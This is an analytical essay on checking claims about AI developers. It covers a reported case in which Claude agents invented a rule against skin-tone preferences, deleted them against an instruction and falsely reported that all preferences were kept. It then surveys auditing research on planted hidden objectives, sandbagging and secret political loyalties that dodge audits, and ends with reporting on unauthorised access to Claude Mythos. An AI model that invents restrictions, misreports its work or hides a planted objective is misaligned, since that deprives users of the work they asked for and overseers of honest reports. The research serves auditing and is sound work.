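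Kozloski had asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to audit the code. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he simply told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged anything. A model given that task is likely to describe ordinary faults as sabotage. It would have been better to ask for a list of every place where the code departed from its specification, without telling the model who wrote what.

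He then published evidence independent of Neon's opinion. According to Mint, it included a production code change, co-authored by Claude Opus 5.5, that listed skin tone as a protected field, and a test in which a member who wanted light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences. Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

This timeline comes from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the code history. On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. Within about 90 minutes, Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity as a "protected trait" and added skin tone. Two days later Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the skin-tone preferences. On 19 November Claude drafted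 a message saying that every preference was included.

The word "silently" is harder to defend. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences", and that the summary sent for review also had a line about it. Kozloski replied that only a bot had read all of the code, and that nobody had asked for the rule.

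He has not released the logs behind the claim about IQ, the more direct accusation of intent. He offered to show researchers the evidence by sharing his screen, but they would see only the files he opened. The published exhibits contain redactions, and Neon wrote the summary of the timeline.

Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed reports like Keeper's to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during long tasks, and said that several models did this. Much of the timeline fits his explanation. One agent invented a restriction, others treated it as settled, and on 20 November another agent copied it into a new task. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles, which Keeper's software did not track, and it is hard to see an ideological reason for that. The disclosures to the engineer and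 the reviewer fit a clumsy system better than a secretive one. Two messages point the other way. One said every preference was in, and an earlier Slack update for leadership left out skin tone, though Claude had been shortening that update.

The exhibits are good evidence that Claude's code broke an instruction and that some of its reports were false, but poor evidence that Anthropic wanted this. Even Arbus's denial leaves open the possibility that Anthropic trained Claude to be careful about race for ordinary reasons and the training carried over into a dating app.

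Many people were ready to believe worse of Anthropic because it had hidden a restriction before. Outsiders learned in June 2026 from the company's own documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would give weaker help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the limits visible a day after launch. Anthropic had estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had only a 26% chance of triggering the limits, and would then have had to recognise a deliberately weakened answer.

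That history makes hidden limits on AI research more believable. It supports Keeper's complaint much less, because the Fable 5 limits targeted work such as training infrastructure and chip design, and Keeper was matching couples. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de "sabotear" su trabajo* (2026) reports that Arbus also said Anthropic no longer degrades answers about AI research, but outsiders cannot check this.

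Other complaints that week also had problems. An artist known as Astropulse showed that an image model built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon did well after 4,000. Arbus replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, complained that Claude would admit to a mistake when confronted but not explain it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Another user got Claude to write that what happened at Keeper "was sabotage". Breunig argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. Claude's "confession" deserves no more weight than Grok's account of its own prompt in May, which became credible only when xAI confirmed that the instruction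 existed.

An outsider could test the broader accusation by giving Claude and its rivals the same coding tasks many times, starting from identical files, with half the tasks described as AI research and half as something harmless. Graders would score the results without knowing which model produced them. If Claude did worse only when the work was labelled as AI research, the accusation would become much more plausible. The tester would still not know whether the cause was a control Anthropic applied to those requests or an objective trained into the weights.

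## Experiments on finding an objective planted in a model

The people who tested Grok and Claude didn't know whether the models had hidden objectives, so their results can't show how often such tests find one when it exists. Researchers measure this by planting an objective themselves. In a blind auditing game, a red team trains a hidden objective into a model, and a blue team that doesn't know the objective tries to find it. Some games also include models with no planted objective, so that researchers can count false positives.

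### Anthropic's game of 2025

Most later work builds on the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Four human teams investigated one model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as exploiting systematic biases in reward models and concealing that it did so. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, in place of human raters. If it gives high scores to some feature for no good reason, the model in training can score well by adding that feature instead of answering better. The red team also trained its model to resist attempts to make it confess.

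Three of the four teams found the planted objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. People usually cite this result to argue for giving auditors more access. It is suggestive, but it rests on one team's failure and can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

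Human teams can't repeat the challenge once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it to an AI investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The investigator had chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internal activity. It too could uncover the hidden goal, and researchers can run it as often as they like.

### Accusing innocent models

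Anthropic's game used only one model, which had a planted objective, so it could not measure how often auditors wrongly accuse a model that has none. The UK AI Security Institute's game could measure false accusations because it included models that had nothing to hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not, but the red team could give its models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

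The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one model correctly, but missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In a further phase of up to 80 person-hours, it could also retrain the models, and it classified two correctly.

In the first phase, the team reported a planted objective in half the models that had one and in all the models that did not. Among these five models, a positive report therefore made a planted objective less likely. Five models are far too few to generalize from, but a director who receives an alarming audit should ask how often the same auditors report planted objectives in models that have none.

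The most useful technique was to train each model briefly on one correct answer to a test question. This restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026), which tested the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. One person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteur models and cleared both innocent ones. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

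### Success by access and by training method

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, enough to compare methods properly. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half the models learned from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour, and half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained half of each group weakly against confessing the behaviour and the other half more strongly.

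An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a board would not want ten accusations from an auditor if nine were false.

The investigator could always chat with the model. The most successful extra tools made the model produce text outside its usual role:

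- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text, with no conversation around it.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message.
- In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model carries on.

These helped only when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without it, they did no better than chat alone, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator did slightly worse than with chat alone when it could read results from *Petri* (2025), Anthropic's tool that uses AI agents to hold test conversations with a model. It tended to follow Petri's leads and neglect its own.

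| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than the one in the table. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success, against 40.2% for chat alone. But on models with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

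This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's human game, where the team without the weights failed. Training data was available in that game, but none of the tools in AuditBench gave it to the investigator. The black-box tools also require more access than a journalist gets from a public app, where she usually can't write the chatbot's side of the conversation.

The red team's training method affected the results about as much as the investigator's tools did. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. A likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them, while a model trained on examples has only learned to act that way. An executive hiding an objective would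 presumably choose the method that is harder to detect, if he knew about it.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles the engineer's allegation. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated people from other AI companies. On the two versions with the weaker training against confessing, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

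Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, report even higher rates. They trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. Prefilling and user sampling revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret, and white-box tools helped less. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. In one test it only had to say whether the model was treating the user as male or female, so a random guess would be right half the time.

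More access may also bring diminishing returns. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to distinguish lies from honest replies in four large models. Access to one layer of a model's internal activity was important, but access to more layers was not.

### A model loyal to one politician

Most of these behaviours show up fairly often. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to have one that almost never does, using about 60,000 invented conversations. If acting on a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They refused if the user had no such views or if the views favoured a different politician.

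In new conversations, the trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the cases where they were trained to, at most 2.5% of cases without the trigger, and at most 1% of cases with the wrong politician.

Lamerton and Roger then varied what the auditor knew. Their basic audit used five techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, each with ten set prompts tried three times. The auditor found nothing in any of the trained models when told only that models can have hidden objectives, when told that secret loyalties exist, or when told the trigger. An auditor who knew the politician's name did a little better. The best result was 17%, from asking the middle-sized model direct questions. When the researchers diluted the harmful conversations with ordinary ones, no technique exceeded about 3%, even when the auditor knew the name.

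Given both the name and the trigger, Petri elicited the loyalty in 40% to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations before any loyalty training, so a tester who looked only at the trained model would have mistaken such answers for proof of a planted loyalty.

### Why random questions miss a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction q of ordinary questions, and the model shows the hidden behaviour with probability r when it does. If the questions are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n questions is:

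P = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

If one question in a million contains the trigger and the model then responds 70% of the time, 100,000 random questions give a 7% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 4.3 million questions, and somebody still has to notice the strange answer among the ordinary ones. But if an insider tells the tester what the trigger is, every question can include it, and three questions give a 97% chance.

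The loyalty experiment is a reason not to rely on that last figure. Its auditors knew the trigger and still found nothing, because the behavior also depended on the right politician. A tip about "users with extreme views" is also much vaguer than an exact phrase.

### What an insider's tip adds

When the behaviour depends on both a trigger and a beneficiary, a tester without a tip has to try every plausible pair. Say she lists 200 triggers and 50 beneficiaries. If she holds 20 conversations for each pair, as Lamerton and Roger did in their automated audits, she needs 200,000 conversations. If an insider names the beneficiary, she needs 4,000. If he names the trigger, she needs 1,000, and if he names both, she needs 20.

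On these numbers, a tip about the trigger is more useful than one naming the beneficiary, because there are more possible triggers to guess. This holds only if the tester tries every beneficiary on the list. The auditors in the experiment had a few set prompts, and the beneficiary's name helped them more.

Naming the dataset may be even more useful, since an investigator could then check the data without examining the model. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each was. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven top-rated conversations were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations was. A person could check that few by hand, and confirming that even one was harmful would justify a proper investigation.

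Random sampling works here because the harmful conversations were common. If somebody hid 250 malicious documents among 10 million, a sample of 100 would have a 0.25% chance of containing any of them. If an employee can name the file, a reviewer could read it in an afternoon. Lamerton and Roger warn that even then, an attacker may be able to write training data that looks harmless.

A subtle loyalty may take more data to plant than a crude one, and so leave more data behind. The same researchers planted a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence triggered a fixed reply, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach a 70% success rate. So if the engineer's chief executive wanted a model that favoured him only in certain situations, slipping a few files into an authorised training run might not have been enough.

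An investigator can use a tip without believing it, because testing a false one takes little effort. The bigger risk is that she finds what she was told to look for. To guard against this in the engineer's case, she could ask the same questions about ten other well-known chief executives and have people grade the answers with the names removed. Lamerton and Roger did something similar by substituting four other politicians. When the prompts included both the trigger and a name, the middle-sized model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. The investigator should also test a version of the model saved before the alleged run. If that version flatters the chief executive just as much, the run did not cause the flattery.

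### Are planted objectives a fair test?

Many researchers worry that planted objectives are too easy to find. Brief extra training changes a small part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed gradually. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did unrealistically well on one kind of secret because the training data contained little else. The tools' advantage shrank when the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations.

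Planted objectives can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team directly trained models to underperform, so the models never had to reason their way to it. A model that chose to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch.

This objection is much weaker for an insider's allegation. It is mainly about whether planted objectives resemble ones that arise by accident, and the engineer says that somebody planted the one she is reporting. Taylor and colleagues say that their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. But a frontier company trying to hide something could use better data and much more training than these researchers did, so their detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low for such a company. A careless executive, however,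 might be as easy to catch as Anthropic's overt saboteurs.

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods. They suggest that simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity might succeed where those methods failed, but no experiment in this section establishes how much white-box access would help against a secret loyalty.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the director sees a 50% chance that the model has the alleged objective, and suppose her auditors never report an objective that isn't there. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in AuditBench's easier document-trained models. If her auditors are that good, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the objective to about 12%. If they find only 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, it lowers the chance to 44%. She can't tell which figure applies, because that depends on how the company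 trained the objective in. If the auditors are looking for a narrow loyalty with a few set prompts and no name, the experiment suggests that a clean result should leave her estimate at 50%.

The cruder bias that the engineer describes should be easier to rule out, since the investigator reliably caught AuditBench's flattering and self-promoting models by chatting with them. If the model shows no favouritism in a careful comparison with other executives, the director can be fairly confident that it has no broad bias towards him. It could still favour him under some condition that nobody tried.

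The director also needs to know that the answers came from the right model. In a test on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues studied a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's internals was decisive in catching this. An auditor who sees only the answers a suspected company sends back would struggle to notice a substitution.

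An audit that finds nothing does not rule out that the chief executive tried to train a narrow loyalty into the model. A hurried attempt could easily fail and leave nothing in the model to find, even though the training run would have taken place and somebody would have hidden it from the board.

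## xAI's Memphis data centre: what power, permits and images reveal

Even a training run that leaves no trace in the model uses chips and electricity, which outsiders can sometimes measure. In Memphis, Tennessee, campaigners flew over an xAI data centre to check official statements about its power supply. They were worried about air pollution, but anyone looking for a secret training run could use the same kinds of evidence.

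### Fifteen turbines or thirty-three

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. xAI soon began installing gas turbines to power the site, which became Colossus 1. Residents noticed them, and on 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department for the site's permits. The department found none, according to the center's own timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The turbines were already there, so the lack of permits on file did not mean that xAI had no turbines.

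In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 at the site, with the help of flights by the organisation SouthWings. The mayor, Paul Young, then said xAI had told him it was running only 15. Ordinary photographs could not settle this, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. Days later the group flew over again with a thermal camera. The Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

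The mayor was passing on the company's figure, so his statement did not corroborate it. The number also matches the permit application, so perhaps someone confused what xAI planned to run with what it was running. The lawyers opposed the permit and chose which pictures to publish. A thermal image captures only one moment, and a turbine stays warm for a while after shutdown, which might explain a few of the hot turbines but hardly 18.

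In June 2025 the lawyers gave notice that they would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights group. They say xAI then removed the turbines that had no permit. In July the county approved the other 15.

### The second site

xAI had the same dispute again across the state line. In July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which now supplies a second data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it would need no permits because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains.

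Residents began complaining about noise that November. In late January 2026 reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant, and several experts analysed the footage. It showed 15 turbines running without permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The reporters also obtained public records showing that 18 of the site's 27 turbines had been in use since at least November. Floodlight was not suing xAI, so its findings did not depend on the lawyers' claims. The records also showed months of use, which a single flight could not.

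The plant kept growing. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reported 33 unpermitted turbines in May. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gave a figure of 57 in June, citing court filings, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gave 59 for July. These figures may not all cover the same turbines, since Mississippi had approved a permit for 41 in March. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

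The NAACP sued in April 2026. xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on legal grounds, including the argument that mobile turbines need no permit. Federal judge Debra Brown rejected this request on 30 October. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* notes that the complaint's figures are still allegations, and that the court had yet to rule on a request for a preliminary injunction. A month after the ruling, the federal government, which had also tried to end the case, asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

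Thermal imaging settled the factual question about xAI's turbines in Memphis within days, but the legal argument about such turbines has lasted more than a year. Likewise, investigators may prove that a secret training run took place and still have to argue about whether anyone had a duty to disclose it.

### Other traces and who holds them

A large data centre leaves many traces besides hot turbines, and different people hold them.

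| Trace | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Imaging companies and their customers | Buildings, cooling units, generators, construction dates |
| Thermal images | Whoever flies the camera | Which equipment is hot at that moment |
| Grid connection | The utility and the grid operator | The most power a site can draw, and its metered use |
| Air, water and building permits | Local and state agencies | Planned generators and cooling, often the owner |
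| Customs and chip sales | Customs agencies, chipmakers, distributors | How many chips reached a buyer or country |
| Cloud contracts | The host and its customer | Who rents the chips, for how long and at what price |
| Construction loans | Lenders and borrowers | The budget, the schedule and sometimes the tenant |
| Suppliers' orders | Makers of turbines, chillers and other parts | What equipment is on its way, and when |
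| Job advertisements | Anyone who looks | The place, the timing and the skills needed |

A journalist can get images, job advertisements and many permits without xAI's help. For most other evidence, she needs a source, a lawsuit or a disclosure that a company is required to make. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had to describe one large contract when it sold shares to the public. Under that contract, Anthropic rents computing at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can leave with three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

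Chip sales can point to undeclared computing, because the chips a company buys have to be somewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, cites Bloomberg reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The reporting suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. That gap would be a reason to look for the chips, but it does not show where they are or what they are used for.

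Epoch estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, by tracing chips that leave legitimate supply chains and by tracing chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree. The estimates are not fully independent, though, because they share some sources.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a site's computing from outside. Analysts look for a building with rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computing equipment can use:

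IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch then estimates the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

These overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment. When Epoch doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

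The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on known chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, and says actual cooling capacity could be double or half the model's figure.

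Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now checks several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

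### From chips to FLOP

Suppose an investigator concludes that a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run achieves 40% of their maximum speed, a share known as utilisation. The site then performs:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a developer falls under California's SB 53, would take:

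10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The assumed speed is conservative. Epoch rates Nvidia's H100 chip at nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs use. At that speed and the same utilisation, the run would take about 15 days.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives Colossus 1 over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the run's 100,000 chips would need very roughly 136 megawatts. The Southaven turbines in the NAACP's complaint average about 18 megawatts each, so seven or eight of them could supply the run. If the 300 megawatts covers only computing equipment, the run would need about 177 megawatts in total, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total power at typically 1.3 times IT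 power.

A site of this size would also cost about $5 billion, at Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Lenders, suppliers and a finance department would probably notice spending on that scale.

An investigator working backwards from an image should carry the error in her power estimate through to the chip count and the length of the run. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the site has between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips, and the run would take between 21 and 41 days. These figures describe only what the site could do, because cooling units do not show how busy the chips are and nothing outside the building confirms the 40%. Her estimate is therefore more useful for ruling out a run too large for the site than for showing that one took place.

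### The same power, a different use

Colossus 1 shows that a data centre's power use reveals little about what the centre is used for. xAI built it mainly for Grok, but in May 2026 Anthropic took over all its computing capacity, mostly to serve Claude users. The turbines and cooling units could have looked the same from the air before and after the change, which outsiders knew about because the companies announced it.

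Colossus 2 is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that it was training the next version of Grok, but the claim comes from Musk. The contract with Anthropic also covers computing there, so some of the site's power may serve a rival's customers. The rest could run experiments or an internal-only model. The lawsuit made public another use, which thermal imaging could not have revealed. According to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit*, the Justice Department argued that the turbines power AI work that supports military operations.

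At other data centres, even the user's identity may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. Epoch says rental arrangements for individual data centres are often secret.

A company could also hide a run inside a publicly known cluster. A tenth of Colossus 1, or 22,000 chips, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 131 days under the assumptions above. If those chips would otherwise have been doing other work, the site's power use would barely change.

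The developer could instead split the run between sites, though this is not easy. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. A developer that planned a split run from the start could use matching chips, but would still have to move a great deal of data between buildings.

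### How large could a hidden site be?

Epoch warns that it can miss data centres below about 100 megawatts. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, a site of that size could hold about 73,000 chips and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly 40 days. So a company might be able to train a model large enough to fall under SB 53 at a site that skilled outsiders had never noticed.

As of 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. Epoch concentrates on the United States and on large data centres, so it has not searched for many of the data centres missing from its database, and their owners may not have been trying to hide them. The 45% figure therefore does not measure the chance of finding a hidden site.

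Some buildings are hard to assess even when analysts know where they are. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

At the other extreme, a company could hardly conceal the existence of a site like Stargate Abilene, though it might conceal what the site was for. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that building such a site takes a few thousand construction workers around two years.

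Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a much more capable opponent, a government secretly conducting large training runs it has promised not to conduct. They expect it could spread one run over many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. With the figures used here, each group would need about 7 megawatts, far below Epoch's limit. Twenty groups would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days if splitting the work didn't slow it down, while one group would need about 19 months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

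In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also plan for determined governments and for the use of thousands of chips over several months. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes.

A company has fewer ways to hide a site than a government does, because it needs permits, investors and suppliers it does not control. But it also has less reason to build a secret site, because it can rent chips under an ordinary contract or use its own and give the job a routine-sounding name.

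### Records that would show what the chips did

Baker and colleagues distinguish searching for hidden data centres from accounting for all the computing at known ones. For the second, an investigator needs records from inside the data centre.

The most useful record is probably the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. It normally shows how many chips each job used and for how long. One job that holds thousands of chips for weeks is probably training, while thousands of short jobs look more like experiments. However, the company controls this log, and an employee running a secret job could give the job a false name or bypass the scheduler.

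A cloud bill may show how many chip-hours each account used, and the accused cannot easily alter it. An investigator can compare the bill's total with the scheduler's. Any large difference needs an explanation. But if the company reserved the chips for a whole year, the bill won't show which week they were busy, so the investigator would also want the host's usage records.

Network traffic helps distinguish training from answering users. Chips exchange large updates to the model during training, whereas answering questions mainly involves sending text out of the building. Heavy traffic between two sites could therefore mean that a training run is split between them, although copying data or backups could also cause it. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing hidden training by limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. They doubt that power use alone would reliably identify training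 if the operator was trying to disguise it.

To tell an internal-only model from one that serves customers, the investigator would need access logs showing whether the requests came from employees or the public. Traffic volumes would not distinguish the two, since both mostly produce text. Verified accounting of chip time could make all these records more trustworthy if the company had set it up before the dispute.

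A board can order managers to produce the scheduler's logs and the bills, and can have an outside investigator ask the host for its usage records. A regulator with the necessary powers could compel the developer or the host to provide these records.

Those powers may extend to data centres abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment, which they call an initial estimate from public data. US authorities might therefore be able to approach an American host about a run that took place abroad.

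In the engineer's case, the records matter far more than the images. If the run she describes used 1,000 chips for nine days, it would have performed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and drawn about 1.4 megawatts. That is less than 0.5% of the power at a site like Colossus 1, too little for anyone to see from an aircraft. But the run would also have used 216,000 chip-hours, and if the company rents its computing, the host may still have a record of which account used them.

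## Reporters' checks on claims about unreleased models

Reporters cannot demand a hosting firm's usage records, so they depend on what sources can show them and what the company will admit. In April 2026, for example, Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who could show the unreleased model at work. That November, Axios had more than two dozen sources but published no transcript or test result to support its most serious claim.

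### One source with a demonstration

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought could help hackers, and said only a limited number of companies could test it. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The story cited one person, who feared reprisal, and "documentation viewed by Bloomberg News". According to SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Next Web, the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

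The source also explained how the group gained access, in passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. A data breach at the training start-up Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models, and the group then used that format to guess where Mythos was online.

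A live demonstration is much better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can edit, but a hoaxer could still put the name "Mythos" on a page that sends questions to a public model. A reporter can make such a hoax harder by choosing the task herself, preferably one that public models usually fail, and asking someone at an approved company to run the same task on the real Mythos. She should take legal advice first, because using the model herself might also count as unauthorised access.

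Even a perfect demonstration would prove only that the source could reach Mythos that day, not that the others could or that they had been using it since the announcement. It also would not prove that the access was unauthorised, because the source was allowed to use other Anthropic models and the limits of that permission would be in a contract. A demonstration by a member with no such contract would have been more convincing.

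The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, and the source could have demonstrated this access in the same way. According to the source, the group had built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. Checking this claim about how the group used the models would require complete usage logs.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, and that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* accurately describes this as confirmation that Anthropic had received a report. That report may have been Bloomberg's own enquiry, in which case the statement corroborates very little. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access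 to Mythos AI model* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, begins by saying that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access, which omits "a report claiming" and so presents the allegation as fact.

Still, Anthropic could presumably have checked for requests to Mythos from that vendor, and it did not deny that there were any. Together with the demonstration, this makes it very likely that someone outside the approved companies accessed the model.

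### Two dozen sources without a demonstration

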